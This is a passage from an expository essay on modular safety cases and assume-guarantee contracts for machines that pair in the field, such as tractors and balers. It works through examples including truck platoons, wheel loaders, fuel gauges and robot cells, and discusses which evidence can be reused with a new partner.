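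At the other extreme, the author can leave the goal undeveloped, and another supplier can then support it without any change to the module. But GSN marks an undeveloped goal with a hollow diamond, the same symbol it uses for an unfinished argument. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the author expects another supplier to support the claim or has more work to do. The diagram looks the same even after engineers write the contract.

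The group's solution was to have the dependent module refer to a contract instead of a supporting module. The contract names the supporting module, and engineers can change the contract without changing the dependent module. If nobody has written the contract yet, a separate symbol under the goal marks it as "to be supported by contract". SCSC recommends contracts when the author does not know who will provide the support, or when that supplier may change.

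Systems that meet in the field need this open form. A baler's manufacturer, for example, cannot name the safety case of a tractor that may not exist yet. But the open form only postpones the contract. A person still has to write the justification in the contract module, and no engineer is present in the field to do so.

Writing all the contracts beforehand would again require too many, one for every pair of tractor and implement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns binding commitments by AI agents, makes the general point that reusing modules avoids repeated verification but that compatibility checks still depend on the combination. ConSerts avoid a separate contract for each pair by restricting what the claims can say. If the industry agrees on a definition of "prevents self-acceleration at a standstill", it can justify one general contract under which any guarantee of that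 property satisfies a demand for it at the same or a less strict integrity level. The machines then apply that contract to each pair. This reduces the work only if manufacturers express their claims and the limits on them in the common terms.

Other researchers want to keep more of the argument available during operation. *Dynamic modular safety cases* are built from modules, and the system re-evaluates their design-time assumptions while it runs. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* argues that systems that reconfigure themselves need safety cases that are developed and assessed automatically at run time. Machines could then compare more than certificates, but software would also make more of the judgements that Trapp wanted to leave to people.

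### Rules that software can check

Automation of any kind needs a more exact definition of a module than a diagram provides. Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, supply one for AdvoCATE, a software tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. They define a module as a tuple:

*M* = ⟨*N*, *l*, *t*, *d*, →⟩

- *N* is the set of nodes, such as goals, strategies and items of evidence.
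- *l* is a family of functions that give each node its type, its text, its metadata and its status.
- *t* gives the target of every node that refers to another module.
- *d* is a description of the module.
- → is the relation that connects nodes, and it may not form loops.

The target of an away goal *x* is a pair *t*(*x*) = (*m*, *n*), where *m* is another module and *n* is a public node in it. If the baler's argument uses the sensor supplier's claim about open doors, *m* is the supplier's module and *n* is that claim. "To be developed" and "to be supported by contract" are separate statuses, so software can list the claims that still need a partner's support separately from unfinished ones.

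Modules can contain other modules, and Denney and Pai define this containment as a hierarchy with individual arguments and contracts at the lowest level. A set of modules is well-scoped if every reference leads to something that exists, the hierarchy allows every reference, and the references do not form a cycle. The set is well-formed if each reference has the right type and data. For instance, an away goal that pointed to a test report would have the wrong type.

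The AdvoCATE tool has been used on the safety case for a system that uses ground-based radar to keep unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. The top-level module relies on separate modules that cover detecting other aircraft, avoiding them, and hazards that the new system might itself introduce. The avoidance module relies on a module with six arguments about phases of flight, such as take-off and entry into the transit corridor. A summary diagram shows which modules depend on which. When someone edits a module, the tool can regenerate the diagram or flag it as out of date.

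These rules would catch a missing module or a circular reference between two suppliers, which a reviewer could easily overlook in a large safety case. They would not catch the partitioning error, because both claims in that example exist and have the right type, and the references between them contain no cycle. *OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable version of GSN, adds a relation for checking whether the contexts or assumptions of connected modules are consistent. However, software could detect the error only if someone expressed "partitions p and q" and "all applications" in terms that it can compare, and plain-language notes rarely allow that comparison.

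### A module for every contract and every link

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) of DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, apply modules to the risk analysis as well as to the finished argument. Their main example is an autonomous ferry. They first tried to write a single safety case for the ferry's navigation, but it needed too many nodes with too many dependencies between them. Responsibility was also split among several companies that did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other.

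The replacement begins with a safety contract for each part of the system. Engineers then identify refinements, the links that show how one part's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. On the ferry, one component detects obstacles and predicts their movement. A second plans the ferry's motion, assuming it receives this information, and a third moves the ferry to the planned position. Another assumption, that someone has entered a valid route and a safe minimum distance, depends on a guarantee from the company that puts the ferry into service.

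Engineers can then assess each contract and each refinement separately. For a contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. For a refinement, they ask whether the first party's guarantee could be true while the second party's assumption was false. On the ferry, the detection component guarantees that it provides obstacle data, and the planning component assumes that it receives them. If a cable between them broke, the guarantee would still be true but the assumption would be false. Both suppliers could miss this fault if each analysed only its own component, because the fault is in the connection.

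The safety case has one module for each contract and one for each refinement. A refinement module serves as a safety case contract, containing the argument from one supplier's guarantee to another's assumption. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, an earlier paper by McGeorge and Glomsrud, gives an example with one system, three components and four refinements, which makes eight modules. It also explains that the system's own module should contain only the system's assumptions, with no direct reference to a component's guarantee, so that engineers can replace the component and redo the refinement without changing the argument about the system. This is the open form of support again, but McGeorge and Glomsrud use it for every link.

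Jaradat and colleagues had studied a later process from the Industrial Avionics Working Group and applied it to the fuel level estimation system in Scania's trucks. In that process, engineers record what each block of the design guarantees and depends on, and match these in the design before they link any claims in the safety case. Jaradat and colleagues call a one-to-one mapping between components and argument modules impractical, partly because one test may cover several components and one team may be responsible for parts of many. McGeorge and Glomsrud address the problem of divided responsibility by drawing module boundaries where responsibility passes from one party to another. That suits independent manufacturers, who already test and sell their machines separately. But a test of the tractor and baler together would still produce evidence that belongs to both modules.

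If a refinement is invalid, the suppliers have to negotiate. One can improve its component, or the other can redesign its own to assume less. Companies building a ferry have months to do this. When a tractor and baler are connected in a field, the only alternatives available are the fallback guarantees in their certificates, so the manufacturers have to work out any other solution beforehand.

McGeorge and Glomsrud also reject integrity levels such as ASIL and AgPL. They argue that technology changes too fast for past experience to show how much rigour a given level should require, and they would have assessors judge the strength of each argument directly. A tractor and baler cannot make that judgement when they connect, so they need a grade that software can compare. An assessor who preferred direct judgement would have to judge the argument during development and then reduce the result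 to a level in the certificate.

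## How is it shown that a guarantee holds when its demands are met?

Suppose a baler's certificate allows full automation provided that the tractor prevents self-acceleration at a standstill with AgPL d. Software can check in the field whether the tractor's certificate meets that demand, but not whether the demand is enough to make the baler safe. The baler's manufacturer has to show this at design time. Schneider and colleagues require the manufacturer to support every claim about a guarantee with suitable evidence and to document the whole argument, including the external demands and what follows from them. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), which draws on more than ten years of work on ConSerts, keeps this requirement.

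### The conditional claim

In logical form, the manufacturer has to show that

(*P* ∧ *E*) → *G*

Here *P* means that the demands are met, *E* means that the runtime evidence is true, and *G* means that the guaranteed property holds. If the certificate allows several combinations of conditions, its whole Boolean function replaces *P* ∧ *E*. The claim covers every situation in the stated environment, so it is false if *P* and *E* are true but *G* is false in even one of them.

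Whether *P* and *E* are true at a given time is a separate claim, which the machines check when they connect and while they work. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction for a contract with an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*. A component is a valid implementation if it satisfies *A* ⇒ *G*, and an environment is valid if it satisfies *A*.

The two claims need different evidence. To test the conditional claim, the baler's engineers have to use a tractor that meets the demand and try to make the baler fail. A test with a tractor that violates the demand shows nothing about the claim, even if the baler behaves perfectly.

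An "if … then" claim is also true whenever its condition is false, so a manufacturer can satisfy it by demanding something impossible. For example, it could guarantee that its baler never injures anyone, provided that the tractor can stop instantly from any speed. No tractor can do this, so the manufacturer meets its obligation even if the baler has no safety measures. The guarantee is useless, because no correct tractor certificate will ever match the demand. It becomes dangerous if a tractor manufacturer certifies instant stopping by mistake, because the baler's guarantee then appears to apply even though no safety measures support it.

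Demands can also be possible but unrealistic. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) has an example with resource managers, programs that each commit or abort their part of a shared transaction. Assuming that no resource manager ever aborts is enough to prove that the example's component keeps the system consistent. The assumption is only for demonstration, and the proof would be of little use for a system in which transactions abort.

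*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes a software component that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a stored position. One of its contracts guarantees that the command to the hydraulics never has a wrong value if the angle sensor and the stored position never have one. The researchers planned to use the component in a very large loader and a small one, but neither machine met this assumption. Meeting it in the small loader would have cost too much.

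The small loader's contract is numerical. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the actuation to 0.01 and the command to 0.01, and the stored position adds no error, the arm stops within 0.04 radians of where it should. The guarantee follows from adding these errors. The safety requirement allows exactly 0.04 radians, so there is no margin. The loader met these assumptions with a better sensor and an error-detecting code for the stored position.

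The same project contains a subtler mistake. One requirement is that the component switches to a safe state if it detects a wrong input. In an earlier technical report by Sljivo and colleagues, the contract for this requirement assumes that the angle reading is between 0 and 3 radians, and guarantees the safe state if the reading is outside that range. The guarantee applies only while the assumption is true, so it never covers a bad angle reading, yet the report lists this contract as satisfying the requirement. The conference version, published later the same year, drops the assumption, so the guarantee does cover bad angle readings. A reviewer can catch such mistakes by requesting, for each guarantee, a realistic situation in which all the conditions are true and the guarantee makes a difference.

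### From a hazard to an open condition

Researchers long paid more attention to evaluating ConSerts than to deriving them. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) write that the design-time engineering behind ConSerts has received only limited research, and they work through it for a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the one behind.

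The derivation starts with a hazard analysis of both trucks together, because the distance between them is not a property of either one. The hazard is that the actual distance is shorter than the safe distance, which Reich and colleagues take from a published model of safe driving:

*d* = *v*<sub>F</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>F</sub> + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*<sub>F</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>L</sub>

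If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The follower travels at speed *v*<sub>F</sub> and takes time ρ to react, during which it might still be accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>F</sub>. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the leader, which travels at *v*<sub>L</sub> and brakes at a rate of at most *b*<sub>L</sub>.

Suppose both trucks travel at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 1 m/s², and decelerations of 5 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the leader. The safe distance is then 18.8 metres. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises to 27.2 metres, and a follower keeping to 18.8 metres would be more than eight metres too close. The follower therefore needs the leader's manufacturer to guarantee a maximum for how hard the leader brakes, whereas an engineer considering only the leader's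 safety would probably have asked for a minimum.

Reich and colleagues rate this hazard ASIL D, the strictest level for cars and trucks. The evidence for this first step is the documented hazard analysis, with a reason for each rating and a review of whether the list of hazards is complete. Reich and colleagues say that the hazard of driving too close is easy to find, but that other behaviours of the platoon need a more systematic search.

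Engineers then work backwards from the hazard to its causes. Reich and colleagues do this on a model of the services that the trucks provide to each other, such as reporting the follower's speed or computing its braking distance. They look for software faults, hardware failures, attacks, and functions that work as designed but are inadequate or open to misuse. Engineers then classify each cause by where it arises. A faulty speed sensor on the follower is an internal cause, which the follower's manufacturer has to handle. A leader that brakes harder than its certificate states is an external cause. Rain can slow the radio link or make the road slippery, and since no partner can guarantee the weather, the trucks have to monitor these conditions as runtime evidence. Fault trees support this step, provided that the model behind them matches the trucks that the companies build.

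For each external cause, the engineers then demand that it not occur, design their own component to tolerate it, or do both. The choice tends to depend on whether the component can detect the failure, as the wheel loader shows. The arm component can recognise an angle reading of 5 radians as impossible and stop, so its engineers chose to tolerate this failure. It cannot recognise a reading that is plausible but wrong, so they demanded an accurate sensor. They also demanded that the signal from the operator's lever never go missing, because the component would otherwise keep moving the arm after the operator had tried to take over.

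The engineers chose a timer instead of demanding hydraulics that never leak. The timer stops the arm's movement if it lasts longer than a set limit, which must be between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full raising time. The large loader takes about 10 seconds to raise a full load, so its limit is between 10 and 12 seconds. The small loader is twice as fast, so it needs a limit of about 5 to 6 seconds.

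If the engineers decide to tolerate a failure, they have to cause it in a test and show that the system detects it and reacts in time. If they make a demand on the partner instead, they have to show that nothing else about the partner could cause the same hazard.

The safety argument for one system ends wherever that system depends on another. Fraunhofer IESE calls these places "intended breaking points" and has engineers write each one as a condition that begins "if another system provides a service with the following properties". The other system has its own assurance case, whose top goal is to provide that service.

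### Turning the argument into gates

Fraunhofer IESE's manual gives rules for translating the finished argument into Boolean functions. The top goal becomes a guarantee, and each endpoint that begins "if another system" becomes a demand. Other endpoints become runtime evidence if engineers can establish them only during operation. An endpoint that a test report already settles can stay in the assurance case. Engineers use an AND gate where the strategy is to argue over all of its subgoals and an OR gate where one subgoal is enough.

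Mistakes in this translation do not all have the same consequences:

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A condition is missing from an AND gate | The system can give the guarantee when a necessary condition is false |
| An OR gate stands where an AND gate belongs | The system gives the guarantee when only one of several necessary conditions is true |
| An alternative is missing from an OR gate | The system withholds the guarantee in some safe situations |
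| An AND gate stands where an OR gate belongs | The system withholds the guarantee although one condition would be enough |

If the system withholds a guarantee without good reason, the operator loses some performance and will probably complain. If it gives a guarantee too easily, the error may go unnoticed until there is an accident, because every check in the function reports success.

Engineers can easily choose the wrong OR gate if they copy the gates from a fault tree. A fault tree describes how a hazard arises, whereas a ConSert describes how the system avoids it, and the gates swap. If either of two causes, *c*₁ or *c*₂, is enough to produce the hazard, the system has to exclude both:

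¬(*c*₁ ∨ *c*₂) = ¬*c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂

The symbol ¬ means "not". If the hazard arises only when both causes occur together, excluding either one is enough, so the ConSert needs an OR gate.

An AND gate needs evidence that its list of conditions is complete. Engineers can check this by going through every cause in the fault tree and finding the internal measure, demand or item of runtime evidence that deals with it. If a cause has none, a branch is missing. In a software timing example from the technical report on the wheel loader, one component's contract includes the compiler settings and a related component's contract omits them. The engineers then have to re-examine the second contract, because its timing guarantee may hold only for settings that nobody recorded.

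An OR gate needs separate evidence for each alternative. *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, shows why this matters with the fuel gauge of Scania's trucks. If the gauge shows more fuel than there is, the engine could stop without warning on a motorway. One component estimates the fuel level from a sensor in the tank and the engine's rate of fuel consumption. Its contract guarantees an estimate within 1% of the true level if some conditions on parameters and tank size hold and either the tank sensor is within 10% *or* the consumption rate is within 1%. The evidence is a simulation under the assumed conditions.

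To support this contract, the engineers would need simulation runs in which only the tank sensor is good and others in which only the consumption rate is. Runs in which both are good would not be enough. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) gives a later version of the example that requires the component's filter to use both inputs, which is a further reason to doubt that one is enough. As written, the contract cannot be right. A tank sensor that always reads 10% too high satisfies the assumption, and if the consumption rate is unusable, no filter could reduce the error to 1%, because nothing in the remaining input would reveal it. Sljivo's model leaves out details of Scania's system, so this is a flaw in the example and not evidence about the trucks. It does show that a wrong OR can be easy to miss, even in a contract that researchers have published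 twice.

The manual says that engineers have to verify that a ConSert contains the right elements, but its specific advice is for later stages. It recommends tests that compare the ConSert with the monitor software generated from it, and a manual review of the code. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos have automated the generation of such monitors in the programming language Rust, but if a gate in the ConSert is wrong, even a perfect monitor will evaluate it as written.

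### A worked example: the robot cell

Fraunhofer IESE's manual gives the whole derivation, with numbers, for a robot cell. The hazard analysis shows that the arm could hit the person who brings the boxes and cause bruises, cuts or fractures. Using a lightweight arm and adjusting its speed to how close people are reduces the risk index from 4 to 1. The speed control has to reach Performance Level d on the integrity scale for industrial machinery.

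The robot's engineers could tolerate contact by limiting the arm's force, and the manual sets a limit of 140 newtons for the risk that the tool pins a hand against the table. For a collision with the moving arm, the robot instead demands enough free time to stop. The robot's assurance case ends with this demand, and the argument continues in the workspace's assurance case. That argument depends on the laser scanner, which has its own assurance case. The robot and the workspace also need runtime evidence from a health and safety engineer, who confirms that the robot's speed modes are properly configured and approves the installation.

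Let the robot demand 0.5 seconds of free time at slow speed and 0.8 seconds at full speed. These and all the other values below are illustrative. The scanner's response time is

*t*₀ = (*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>i</sub>) · *n* + *t*<sub>p</sub>

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the time for one scan, *t*<sub>i</sub> is extra time for protection against interference, *n* is the number of times the scanner evaluates a result, and *t*<sub>p</sub> is the processing time. With the scanner settings from the earlier calculation, no interference time and no surcharge for reflections, the response time is again 95 ms and the minimum zone is 1,332 mm deep.

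If the zone is 2,500 mm deep, the remaining 1,168 mm gives

1,168 mm ÷ 1,600 mm/s = 0.73 s

The workspace's engineers deduct 50 ms for network delays, so the workspace can guarantee 0.68 seconds. This meets the demand for slow speed but not the one for full speed. A zone 192 mm deeper, at 2,692 mm, would be just enough for full speed.

This conclusion is only as good as the numbers, and each of them needs its own evidence:

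| Number | Illustrative value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time, interference time, evaluations | 30 ms, 0 ms, 2 | Record of the settings in the installed scanner |
| Processing time | 35 ms | Scanner's data sheet |
| Tolerance, reflection surcharge | 100 mm, 0 mm | Scanner's handbook, and an inspection for reflective surfaces |
| Mounting height | 300 mm | Measurement after installation |
| Approach speed and formula | 1,600 mm/s | The edition of ISO 13855 in force |
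| Zone depth | 2,500 mm | Scanner settings, and a test at the edge of the zone |
| Network delay | 50 ms | Worst-case analysis, or measurements under full load |
| Free time demanded by the robot | 0.5 s and 0.8 s | Braking tests for each speed mode |

The braking tests have to cover the worst case. Fraunhofer IESE notes that the arm takes longer to stop when it moves faster or carries a heavier load, and that an arm in a high position may be closer to the edge of the workspace. If the robot can measure its load, its manufacturer could add a demand for less free time when the load is light. This demand would be another alternative in the certificate and would need its own braking tests.

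The number of evaluations affects the guaranteed time far more than the scanner's height does. If the scanner were 100 mm above the floor instead of 300 mm, the guaranteed time would fall by 50 ms, and the robot could still run slowly. The manual gives a range of 2 to 16 evaluations, and a technician might raise the number to stop dust from triggering the scanner. With 16, the response time is 515 ms and the guaranteed time falls to 0.26 seconds, too little even for slow speed. If the certificate still contained the old value, the robot would go on running. The engineers therefore have to tie each guaranteed time to a particular scanner configuration.

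The calculation assumes a walking speed, and the manual lists a fast approach as a remaining risk. Someone running at 3 m/s would leave only about 0.3 seconds of free time. The manual's far-zone guarantee covers approaches at up to 2 m/s, faster than the calculation assumes. At 2 m/s the free time is about 0.52 seconds, barely enough for slow speed. An engineer who wanted to use that guarantee to justify a faster mode would have to repeat the calculation with 2 m/s.

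Every delay must also appear in the calculation exactly once. In the manual, the scanner's response time belongs to the scanner, the network delay to the workspace, and the robot's electrical response time to the robot. If the workspace's engineers thought the robot's supplier had already allowed for the network delay, they would guarantee 0.73 seconds. A robot that needed 0.7 seconds would then pass the check although it had only 0.68, and each company's calculation could still look correct by itself.

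The workspace also shows how AND and OR gates work together. Suppose the cell has two open sides, and that a fence or a scanner can protect each of them. With *f* for a fence, *s* for a scanner that reports its zone clear, and *a* for the approval of the installation, the guarantee is

*g* = (*f*₁ ∨ *s*₁) ∧ (*f*₂ ∨ *s*₂) ∧ *a*

If an engineer joined all four protective measures with OR, a fence on one side would justify the guarantee for both sides, and a worker could walk up to the moving arm from the other side. The floor plan is the evidence for the AND gate between the sides, and it must show that there is no third way in. The manual's risk assessment likewise requires other barriers wherever an area is outside the scanner's field of view.

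### Generating the argument from contracts

Writing these arguments takes a lot of time. Sljivo and colleagues cite an estimate that certification accounts for 25 to 75% of development costs. If a supplier has safety contracts for a component and has linked each to its evidence, software can generate part of the argument.

The method separates contracts from requirements. A requirement states what a particular vehicle needs, such as a valid fuel reading within two seconds of starting. The contract states how long the component takes, so the supplier can use the same contract for a vehicle with a different limit. For the fuel gauge, the vehicle's requirement allows an error of 5%, and the contract guarantees 1%.

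The software starts with the goal that the component satisfies its safety requirements and divides it into three subgoals: the component's strong contracts are satisfied, its weak contracts meet the requirements of this vehicle, and the contracts do not contradict one another. For each requirement, the software then adds a goal for every related contract and another that these contracts together are correct with respect to the requirement.

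When the software reaches a contract that makes an assumption about another component, it searches for a contract that supports that assumption. For example, the fuel estimator can assume a consumption rate within 1%, and the engine management system guarantees one within 0.4%, provided that its data from the engine are less than 0.3 seconds old. The software therefore adds an away goal that refers to the engine management system's argument. Where it finds no evidence, it leaves the goal undeveloped so that the safety manager can see the gap.

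The method can produce different arguments for the same component. The very large wheel loader works on closed sites and does not need a precise arm, so its argument omits the requirement for accurate positioning. The small loader works in public places, and its argument includes that requirement and the contract that limits the error to 0.04 radians.

Sljivo later developed these rules into two argument patterns, which are templates that engineers or software can fill in. The requirement pattern asks whether the contracts express the requirement correctly and whether the component satisfies them. The contract-satisfaction pattern then divides the claim that a component satisfies a contract into three goals:

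1. The contract is sufficiently complete.
2. The surroundings satisfy the contract's assumptions.
3. If the component has parts, the contracts of the parts together justify the contract of the whole.

For the goal about parts, Sljivo uses OCRA, a program that checks whether every part's assumptions hold and whether the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole. This shows that the contracts fit together in the model, but Sljivo calls for additional evidence that the real component behaves as its contract describes.

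Evidence that a guarantee holds when its demands are met belongs under the goal about completeness. Sljivo calls a contract sufficiently complete if it is acceptably unlikely to omit a property whose absence would make it invalid. To support this, engineers have to base the guarantee on test or simulation results and record the test conditions in the assumptions. The assumptions must not be wider than those conditions. For instance, if the engineers simulated tanks of 230 to 1,000 litres, the contract cannot cover a tank of 1,200 litres.

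For systems that meet in the field, the goal about assumptions on the surroundings has to stay open at design time. It becomes the list of demands and runtime evidence in the ConSert. A baler's manufacturer can finish the goals about completeness and parts before selling the machine, and together these establish the conditional claim. If the manufacturer also marked the goal about assumptions as complete, based on tests with its own tractor, it would be claiming an unconditional guarantee that it cannot support.

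Critics of automation in safety cases worry that engineers will think less critically about an argument that software has written. Sljivo replies that the engineer who writes the contracts does this thinking instead, and that the safety engineer still has to adapt and review the result. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the review, because the software only copies what engineers have entered. For each item of evidence, the software writes a goal claiming that the item supports the contract with a stated level of confidence, which it takes from a field in the record.

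Those records can be sparse, as in the wheel loader project. Its contracts have eight items of evidence, including test results, an inspection report and analyses of how failures spread through the component. Each item has a field for an argument that the evidence can be trusted, but five of the eight fields are empty. The engineers judged by inspection whether the contracts were sufficient for each requirement.

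## Which evidence can be reused with a new partner?

Once a manufacturer has shown that its guarantee follows from its demands, it will want to use the same evidence with every later partner. *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, by Graydon and Bate, examines how much of that evidence would still count for software components that developers build into several different vehicles. Reusing the code saves little if engineers have to produce the costly certification evidence again.

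Their example is again a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles. One controller reads a sensor in the tank, filters out the effect of sloshing and sends the fuel level over the vehicle's network. A second controller drives the gauge and a low-fuel lamp. Because some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power, the risk from a misleading gauge would merit ASIL C, the second-strictest level for road vehicles. Variants of the system go into vehicles with different tanks, fuels and processors.

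### The type and the instance

Graydon and Bate distinguish a component type, which is the reusable form of a component, from a component instance, which is the component as installed in one particular system. One component in the fuel gauge, the sensor reader, turns the sensor's reading into a percentage:

*f*<sub>o</sub> = max(0, min(100, ⌊100 × (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>) / (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>)⌋))

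Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the reading, *f*<sub>min</sub> is the reading for an empty tank and *f*<sub>max</sub> is the reading for a full one. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down", and the outer functions keep the result between 0 and 100.

Developers qualify the type by showing that the guarantee follows from the stated assumptions. Ideally, an assessor checks this only once. Developers qualify an instance by showing that the assumptions hold in that vehicle and that nothing about the vehicle undermines the evidence.

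Suppose the first truck's sensor reads 200 when the tank is empty and 1,000 when it is full. A reading of 360 means the tank is 20% full. The manufacturer reuses the component in a gas-powered truck, whose sensor reads 300 when empty and 900 when full, so 360 now means 10%. If the engineers forget to change the two settings, the gauge still shows 20% at that reading, twice as much fuel as there is. The component still computes its formula correctly and the evidence for the component type is still valid, but this instance is unsafe.

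Engineers tend to check settings like these less carefully than code. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes the faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw, the company's first analysis was essentially that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since then.

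Graydon and Bate set three conditions for reusing the type's part of the safety case. The safety requirement assumed in that part must satisfy the new system's actual requirement, the documented assumptions must hold, and safety analysts must find nothing in the new setting that undermines the evidence. Software could check the first two conditions if engineers wrote the requirements and assumptions in comparable terms, but the third requires an open-ended search.

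### Why test results may not transfer

Only object code, the machine instructions that the processor executes, affects safety directly. A mistake in the design or source code matters only if it leads to a mistake in the object code. Developers rarely use the same object code in two systems, because a new processor usually means compiling the source code again. A compiler bug or a wrong setting can then change how the component behaves, so developers have to run the tests again on the new processor, even if the requirements, source code and test plan are unchanged.

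Timing measurements are even harder to reuse. In one of Graydon and Bate's contracts, the sensor reader's main task takes at most 1 millisecond. This assumes that a particular compiler produced the code without optimisation, and that a particular processor runs it at about 200 MHz with its caches off and no interruptions. The same object code can take a different time on a processor that has the same instruction set but a different internal design. Graydon and Bate label this contract "informative only" because it helps an engineer choose a component, but the safety case needs new measurements. The same applies to memory use, which they would rather measure for a whole program than for each component.

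Test plans are easier to reuse than test results. Once an inspection has shown that a plan covers certain requirements, nobody has to repeat the inspection for a new processor. Graydon and Bate therefore propose two argument modules for each component. One contains the claims that the assessor has already checked, and the other is a template with gaps for the new test results. But even the plan can depend on the vehicle. Tests at readings of 200 and 1,000 check the limits of the first truck's sensor, but not those of the gas-powered truck's sensor, which are 300 and 900. Huber describes a similar division for RTEMS, an operating system that runs on many kinds of hardware. Its performance requirements are benchmarks that each project runs on its own hardware.

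A review of whether a component meets its specification can remain valid in another system, but a review of whether the specification is right cannot, because the answer depends on that system's hazards. In *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, Conmy and Bate restrict the component's own argument mainly to the first question. They also propose recording the reviewers' competence, the age of the evidence, and the version and configuration it concerns. If the evidence is a record of safe use in earlier systems, they require a comparison of the old and new settings, which might, for example, have the same processor but different operating temperature ranges.

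| Evidence | Reuse | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of which requirements a test plan covers | Reusable | It concerns documents that stay the same |
| Automated check that source code follows language rules | Reusable | It supports claims about the source code, but not about the compiled program |
| Test cases | Under conditions | New settings do not move the limits that the tests should check |
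| Functional test results | Under conditions | Object code, processor and settings stay the same |
| Analysis of how the component can fail | Under conditions | Engineers reassess the consequences in the new system |
| Record of earlier use | Under conditions | The settings and hazards are similar |
| Execution time and memory use | Specific to one system | They depend on the whole program and its hardware |
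| Integration tests | Specific to one system | They concern a particular combination |
| Hazard analysis | Specific to one system | A component is hazardous only through what the system does |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a comparable scheme. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active guidance, a supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit for each objective of the aviation software standard, and lists its assumptions and the work left for the integrator. Full credit means that no work remains on that objective. If the supplier assumed a particular compiler and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses the credit for the objectives concerned. The FAA expects integrators to do the timing, memory and integration work themselves, and it emphasises in its acceptance letters that accepting a component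 in one project does not approve it in any other.

### When only the partner is new

Test evidence is easier to reuse for tractors and balers than for the fuel gauge, because the tractor's manufacturer installs the software on its own controllers and tests it there before selling the machine. Coupling a baler to the tractor does not require recompiling any software, so the tests of the tractor's object code remain valid. The timing measurements also remain valid if the baler does not affect the software's timing.

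The baler may well affect the tractor's response time and braking. It sends messages that the tractor has to process, and its weight pushes against the tractor when they brake on a slope. If the tractor's manufacturer measured response time on a quiet network, that measurement may be wrong for a baler that sends ten times as many messages. The manufacturer can test up to a stated message rate and towed weight, and make both limits conditions of its guarantee. The test results can then be reused with any partner within those limits.

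*ECM Contracts* (2026) provides some evidence that conditions of this kind catch real faults. It compares contracts for robot software components with documented failures. Conditions on resources and on named changes between versions predicted failures that interface checks alone missed, and the checker accepted every sound combination in a control set.

After a software update, the partner stays the same but the manufacturer has a new instance to qualify. Even if the wording of the tractor's certificate doesn't change, the manufacturer has to rerun the affected tests. Identifying those tests is difficult. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, re-establishing only the affected evidence when a subsystem is replaced is still a research objective.

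### The assumptions nobody listed

Graydon and Bate's strongest objection would apply even if engineers checked every stated condition. Let *A* be the assumptions that the developers listed, *U* the ones they missed, and *G* the guarantee. The contract claims that

*A* → *G*

but the component really satisfies only

(*A* ∧ *U*) → *G*

The tests do not reveal the difference if *U* is true in all of them. In a new system, *A* may be true and *U* false, and then the guarantee can fail even though every check passes. Formal proof cannot rule this out, because nobody can prove that a mathematical model includes everything important about the real world. Listing the assumptions carefully cannot rule it out either, because developers do not reliably know what their software depends on. Graydon and Bate conclude that satisfying the assumptions is not enough, and that engineers must analyse safety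 in the system where the component will run.

For the claim about developers, they cite *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability* (Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan, 2005), which studied a simple model of a smooth ball falling through a fluid. Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to list the conditions under which the model would be valid, such as the ball's mass staying constant. Together the nine found 29 conditions, but the best participant found only 21, and the next two found 19 and 16. Spiegel and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

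This was a small contest, and some of the 29 conditions would never matter for a tractor, such as the one excluding effects of general relativity. But the model was far simpler than a farm machine, and the participants could ignore how a computer would run it. The study suggests having several teams list the assumptions separately and then combining their lists.

Missed assumptions have caused serious failures, such as the Ariane 5 crash. Conmy and Bate note that the rocket's engineers did little extra testing of the subsystems they had reused unchanged. Shaw describes a 1995 project that tried to build a system from reusable components, which their developers had documented in good faith. Several components were written as if they alone controlled the program's main loop, and none of the developers had realised this could conflict with other components.

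New assumptions can also arise after a product's release. In another of Shaw's examples, a developer of software for measuring semiconductor wafers changed some data meant only for internal use, and customers complained because they had come to depend on it. Even correcting an error can cause the same problem. If a tractor reports its speed as slightly too low and a baler's engineers compensate, a later correction in the tractor will make the baler's figure too high.

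Graydon and Bate call the contracts of components built for unknown users "guesses about what might be required". The fuel estimator's developers might not specify what it does with an input above 100%, and a customer who needs to know would then have to specify the behaviour and provide the evidence. Developers might also not think it worth mentioning that a component briefly blocks all interrupts, the signals that make a processor deal with something urgent. This is harmless in some systems but could delay an emergency stop in others.

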